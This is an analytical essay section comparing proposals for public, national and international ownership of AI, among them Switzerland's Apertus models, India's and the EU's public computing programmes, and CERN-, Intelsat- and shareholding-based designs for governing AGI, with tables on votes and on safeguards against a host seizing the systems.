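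Foreigners would get nothing from an American fund. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argues that AI comes from "the collective knowledge of humanity" and so its wealth must benefit humanity, but his fund would pay only Americans. A Kenyan whose writing helped to train a model, and who later lost a job to it, would have no claim. Malaysia's government has been studying a fund of its own, but it can't tax OpenAI's shareholders. It would have to buy shares at the market price, or charge developers for something they need in Malaysia, such as land and electricity for data centres. Sanders could fairly reply that Congress answers to Americans and that any fund has to start somewhere, which defends the bill as national policy but doesn't reconcile it with his claim that the wealth must benefit humanity.

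### The five questions for shares and dividends

| Question | OpenAI's wealth fund | Sanders's fund | Anthropic's fund | Universal basic compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | No | Partly: public directors could raise questions | No | No |
| Equal say | No: equal income but no say | Partly, through the president and Senate | No | No: equal compute but no joint decision |
| Effect | None on what companies build | Potentially large, mostly by blocking decisions | None on what Anthropic builds | Small, unless citizens own most of the compute |
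| Goodwill | Only if the law guarantees the payment | Yes for companies; doubtful for the government | No: Anthropic owns the fund | Only if courts can enforce each person's share |
| Durability | Unproven | Unproven | No | Unproven, but people could withhold compute |

Alaska's fund depends less on politicians' goodwill than most of these arrangements, because politicians cannot spend its principal without voters' approval. An AI fund could adopt the same rule from the start and also protect the dividend, which Alaska did not do.

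## AI built by public bodies or owned across borders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that an American AGI project would give no ownership or influence to the about 95.8 per cent of the world's people who aren't American. This would be true even if Americans' control of AGI were perfectly democratic. Their exclusion could matter far more than most foreign policy does. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* speculates that the first project to develop superintelligence might quickly be able to disarm every other military power and stop anyone else from catching up.

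A few countries outside the United States have some leverage over AI. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Dutch voters elect the parliament that can restrict exports of those machines. The European Union can order a model off its market. Most countries have neither a supplier like ASML nor a market as large as the EU's. They could build their own AI or own a share of somebody else's.

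### Switzerland's Apertus

In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) published Apertus, a family of language models they had trained on a public supercomputer in Lugano. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The training text was 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of it was not English.

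Training takes roughly six computing operations per parameter per token, so the larger model needed about 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, operations. That is about a sixteenth of the amount above which Illinois will require audits. The team used up to 4,096 chips at once and about 6 million chip-hours in all. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, this would cost about $15 million, not counting salaries or failed experiments.

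Most developers of open-weight models publish little beyond the weights. The Swiss team also released its code, intermediate versions of the model, and the scripts for rebuilding the training data. This makes hidden behaviour easier to find, because an outside investigator can have everything the developers had. But publication doesn't make a model easy to understand. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), which assessed the public summary of the training data, gave one section full marks for completeness but 67 out of 100 for comprehension.

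The team also let website owners withdraw pages that had already been collected, which commercial developers rarely allow. Owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI companies not to collect their pages. The team took the refusals it found in January 2025 and removed those owners' pages from older collections of web text too. A newspaper could therefore keep its archive out of the model, but someone who had posted on another person's website could not do the same for their posts.

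Three researchers, Martin Jaggi, Antoine Bosselut and Imanol Schlag, lead the project, and EPFL's *Apertus* mentions a steering committee for the wider Swiss AI Initiative. Swiss voters elect parliament, parliament elects the government, and the government appoints the board that oversees both universities. So voters are connected to the model, but only through several bodies that each have many other responsibilities. The team trains the model to follow a published charter of values, which neither parliament nor the voters had to approve.

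Swiss citizens have an unusual way to intervene. If 100,000 of them sign a proposal to amend the constitution within 18 months, the country must vote on it. They can also force a vote on a new federal law with 50,000 signatures. In one such vote in 2021, 64 per cent of voters rejected a law that would have let private companies issue electronic identity documents. The government then proposed a state-issued version, which voters narrowly approved in September 2025. Nobody has forced a vote on Apertus, but the Swiss could decide who builds their AI in the same way.

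### How good a public model is

Apertus was well behind the best models when it appeared. Codesota's *Apertus-70B* lists a score of 65 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. OpenAI had reported 86 per cent for GPT-4 on the same test in 2023. Version 1.5, released in July 2026, can read images, reason before it answers and take in four times as much text at once, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The technical report with its benchmark results was due later, so the launch gave little basis for judging how far the gap had closed.

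The developers of Apertus are not trying to close the gap with frontier models completely. In CSCS's announcement (2026), Schlag said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a news outlet in Basel uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. In Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026), a Swiss company that builds on Apertus says it often prefers the model for translation between the national languages. But Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* describes a chatbot for questions about the city of Zurich that uses Apertus only in its experimental version. The main version runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

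Apertus does more for individual sovereignty than for collective sovereignty. Anyone in the world can download it, run it, inspect it and keep their copy if the Swiss stop offering it. But a woman in Nairobi cannot vote on the next version, and no version so far lets her or the Swiss influence what the frontier companies build.

### Public computers in India and Europe

Other governments pay for computers and let companies and researchers build the models. The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years and rents out more than 38,000 chips at subsidised prices, often below a dollar an hour. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, cites reports that the state might take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a leading Indian developer, in return for this support. The European Union plans to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories",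 data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Companies and governments would share the cost.

In both programmes, officials decide who gets the computing time. An Indian citizen can use the country's freedom of information law to ask which start-ups received chips, and the government normally has to answer within 30 days. But she has no say in the choice. A programme could let citizens vote on how to divide some of the computing time among projects, but neither of these does.

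A public programme can make a country more independent without giving its citizens any more power. Suppose India's tax department replaces an American model with an Indian one. An order from Washington could no longer shut the system down, but the same officials would set the threshold for audits, and a shopkeeper picked out for one would have the same right of appeal as before. He might even be worse off. An American supplier could refuse to help the department target the government's critics, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon. An Indian start-up that depends on the government for its chips and its largest contract would find it harder to refuse.

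Kalash wants governments to take stakes in AI companies without controlling them, because a state that could direct a model might use it for surveillance or ideological control. That worry is sensible, but a stake without control also gives citizens no control, so it would have to come with some other way for them to decide.

### Three ways to own AGI across borders

People who want several countries to share AGI usually model their proposals on an existing institution. Examples include CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954, and Intelsat, a consortium that governments formed in 1964 to own a worldwide network of communications satellites. Bostrom's Open Global Investment model is based on the ordinary listed company. Investors anywhere could buy shares in AGI companies, and the host government would set safety rules and promise not to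 seize the companies or tax them punitively.

| | CERN | Intelsat | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting rule | One vote per member state | Votes in proportion to use of the network | Votes in proportion to shares, with some shares carrying extra votes |
| Who pays | Member states, according to national income | Member states, which earned a return | Private and public investors |
| Who can leave | Any member, after giving notice | Any member, after giving notice | Any shareholder who finds a buyer |
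| What stops the host from seizing the machines | Treaties that bar officials from entering without consent | Little, though members owned the ground stations that the satellites needed | Property law, investors' influence and data centres in several countries |

Spain left CERN in 1969 and rejoined in 1983, which shows that a country can leave and return without ending a project. CERN is a less useful guide to secrecy because it publishes its results. An AGI laboratory would have to protect its weights from theft while employing people from dozens of countries, some of them under diplomatic protection, which Bostrom thinks would be very difficult. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* raised the same problem on a forum and suggested that it alone could make a multinational project fail.

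Intelsat is closer to what the United States might accept. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee of at least 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell after 60 days to 8.5 per cent, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped the American share at 40 per cent and added an assembly in which each country had one vote.

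Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this design and includes a draft treaty. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the project's work. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founders 15 per cent between them. The treaty would reserve 10 per cent to be shared among all countries that kept to the rules, and sell the remaining 23 per cent to other countries and to companies. Ordinary matters would need only a majority of votes, so the United States could decide them alone. Releasing weights, deploying a model or changing the values it is trained on would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the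 founders.

The founders together would hold 67 per cent, just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions, so they could make every one without anyone else's votes. If companies, which would get no votes, bought the whole 23 per cent and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 per cent, enough to reach two-thirds alone. The only check left would be the rule that six of the nine founders must agree. The draft has no procedure for members to leave. Forethought presents all this as unfinished work and concedes that so small a group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population".

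Bostrom's model is the least dramatic of the three because it is already partly in place. He calls it "basically the status quo" in a later version of the paper and says he doesn't hold it with great conviction. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought the industry closer to this model, since many foreigners can now buy the company's shares. But the founders kept just over half of the general vote. Foreign shareholders could also lose access to models they partly own if the US government repeated its June order against foreign users.

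### How many votes a small country would get

Rwanda has about 14 million people and an economy of about $15 billion a year. The table compares its share of the votes in a worldwide project under three rules. For the second rule, every country pays in the same fraction of its national income. For the third, Rwandans together invest $15 million in a company worth $1.5 trillion, with one vote per share.

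| Rule | Rwanda's share of the votes |
|---|---|
| One state, one vote, with 193 states | 0.52% |
| Votes by money paid in | 0.013% |
| Votes by shares held | 0.001% |
| *Rwanda's share of world population* | *0.17%* |

The first rule gives Rwanda three times the votes its population would justify, and the others give it far fewer. Buying 1 per cent of the company would cost Rwandans as much as their country produces in a year. Forethought's formula falls between the first two rules. If all 193 states kept to the rules, Rwanda's share of the reserved equity would be about 0.035 per cent, too little for a board seat, which requires more than 1 per cent.

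A country's share of the votes can also overstate its power. Rwanda's 0.52 per cent under the first rule could break a tie, but where the United States holds 52 per cent and a simple majority decides, no other country's votes can affect the result.

Giving each state one vote still does not give people an equal say, because Tuvalu's 10,000 inhabitants get as much power as India's 1.46 billion. Governments cast these votes, and some do not answer to their citizens. Rwanda's president officially won 99 per cent of the vote in 2024, so his government's vote may not reflect what Rwandans want. Shareholding has one advantage here, since a Rwandan who can afford a share can vote against her government's wishes.

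### What would stop the host from seizing the machines

A country that shares control of AGI with a more powerful host risks the host later confiscating the company that runs it. Bostrom expects rich and influential people in the host country to resist confiscation if they own shares, as local business families do when a mining company brings them in as co-investors. He would also place some of the data centres abroad, so that the host government could not seize everything.

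He also describes a technical lock. Suppose nine countries each hold a secret key, and the data centres keep running only while at least four of them send a signed message every week. Two countries could not shut the data centres down by withholding their messages, but six could. Forethought would add switches that each founder's leaders could use. It would also encrypt the weights and split them, so that six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

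These locks would make a seizure slower and easier to notice, but might not prevent it. The host's soldiers control the building, and engineers with enough time could replace the parts that check for messages. A model also has to be decrypted to run, so a host that got into a working system might copy it. Half of the computing power in Forethought's plan would be in the United States. If the AGI could already do most military and scientific work, the host might need it for only a few weeks before the other members' switches stopped mattering.

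Foreign owners face dangers besides seizure. Bostrom's proposal leaves the host government free to ban products, vet staff and restrict exports, and he accepts that the US government might use these powers to keep the best systems from foreigners. The Pentagon put Anthropic under great pressure without confiscating anything. Foreign shareholders would have the same protection as American ones against losing their property, but very little protection against an order that made the company serve one country first.

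### Money, time and wealth

To lead, a public project would have to spend much more than governments do now. CERN spends about $1.5 billion a year, while Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised about $94 billion. That is roughly 75 times India's five-year budget for its AI mission and four times what the EU hopes to raise for all its gigafactories.

This gap is partly a choice, since the nine countries in Forethought's plan produce about $50 trillion a year between them, and 1 per cent of that would be $500 billion. Following the leaders would cost much less, but public builders who follow cannot decide whether the next, more dangerous system gets built. To make that decision, they would need either far more money or a treaty that stops everyone else.

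Intelsat shows that an international treaty can be agreed quickly. Congress authorised a global satellite system in August 1962, the first members signed in August 1964, and the network covered the world by 1969. The negotiators were quick partly because they put off the hard questions, but largely because they kept the group small and left out the people who would have had the least power under the treaty. Within a month of Congress's decision, American officials had decided not to involve the United Nations or developing countries, partly because they expected those countries to want one vote each.

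Countries that accepted a weak position in 1964 got a better one nine years later. Everyone had expected the American lead to shrink, so the allies had some reason to wait. With AGI the leader's advantage might grow, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States would then be less willing to trade away its later influence. A country that accepts a temporary agreement on AGI should assume it might be permanent.

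The objection to share ownership is that wealthier people get more votes. Bostrom answers that the alternatives could be worse. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and foreigners had none, the coefficient for the world would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, which makes it more equal by this measure.

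Open investment would include more people than the national project, but it could also give a small minority much more power. In the national project, Americans, who are 4.2 per cent of humanity, would share control equally, so no group containing 1 per cent of the world's people could have more than 24 per cent of it. Under open investment, the richest 1 per cent could have about half of the votes, because they own almost half of the world's wealth and probably an even larger proportion of its shares.

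Special share classes could widen the difference between investors' share of the votes and their share of the profits. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares carry 1,000. If a company issued a billion ordinary shares and a million special shares, the special shareholders would have half of the votes and 0.1 per cent of the profits.

Bostrom also suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people who can't afford them, and let those people decide how to vote. This is the part of his model most useful to citizens, but the model doesn't require anyone to do it. A treaty could require it by setting aside a block of voting shares for everyone outside the host country and letting an assembly drawn by lot from those people decide how to vote.

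### The five questions for public and shared AI

The answers in the last three columns assume that somebody builds each institution as its supporters describe it.

| Question | Public AI in Switzerland, India and the EU | CERN-like laboratory | Intelsat-like consortium | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Partly: the Swiss can force a vote, others rely on legislators | Partly, through governments | Partly for citizens of the founders, barely for others | Partly, for large shareholders |
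| Equal say | Roughly, for national voters; no for foreign users | Equal for states, not for people | No: the United States holds 52% | No: votes follow wealth |
| Effect | Small on frontier AI | Large only if the laboratory leads | Potentially large | Small for most people |
| Goodwill | Yes for copies of Apertus already downloaded; no for future versions | Doubtful if the host turns hostile | Partly: switches and split weights, untested | Partly, against confiscation only |
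| Durability | Unproven | Unproven | Unproven, though keys do not depend on citizens' work | Unproven |

The international designs mostly protect governments from one another. If nine leaders each held a key, they could stop the United States from taking over the project, but they could also agree to use it against their own populations. To protect citizens as well, each legislature could appoint its country's keyholder for a fixed term, and a court could order that person to withhold the weekly message. Officials in other countries could then block a president who wanted to misuse the system, and he could not dismiss or arrest them.
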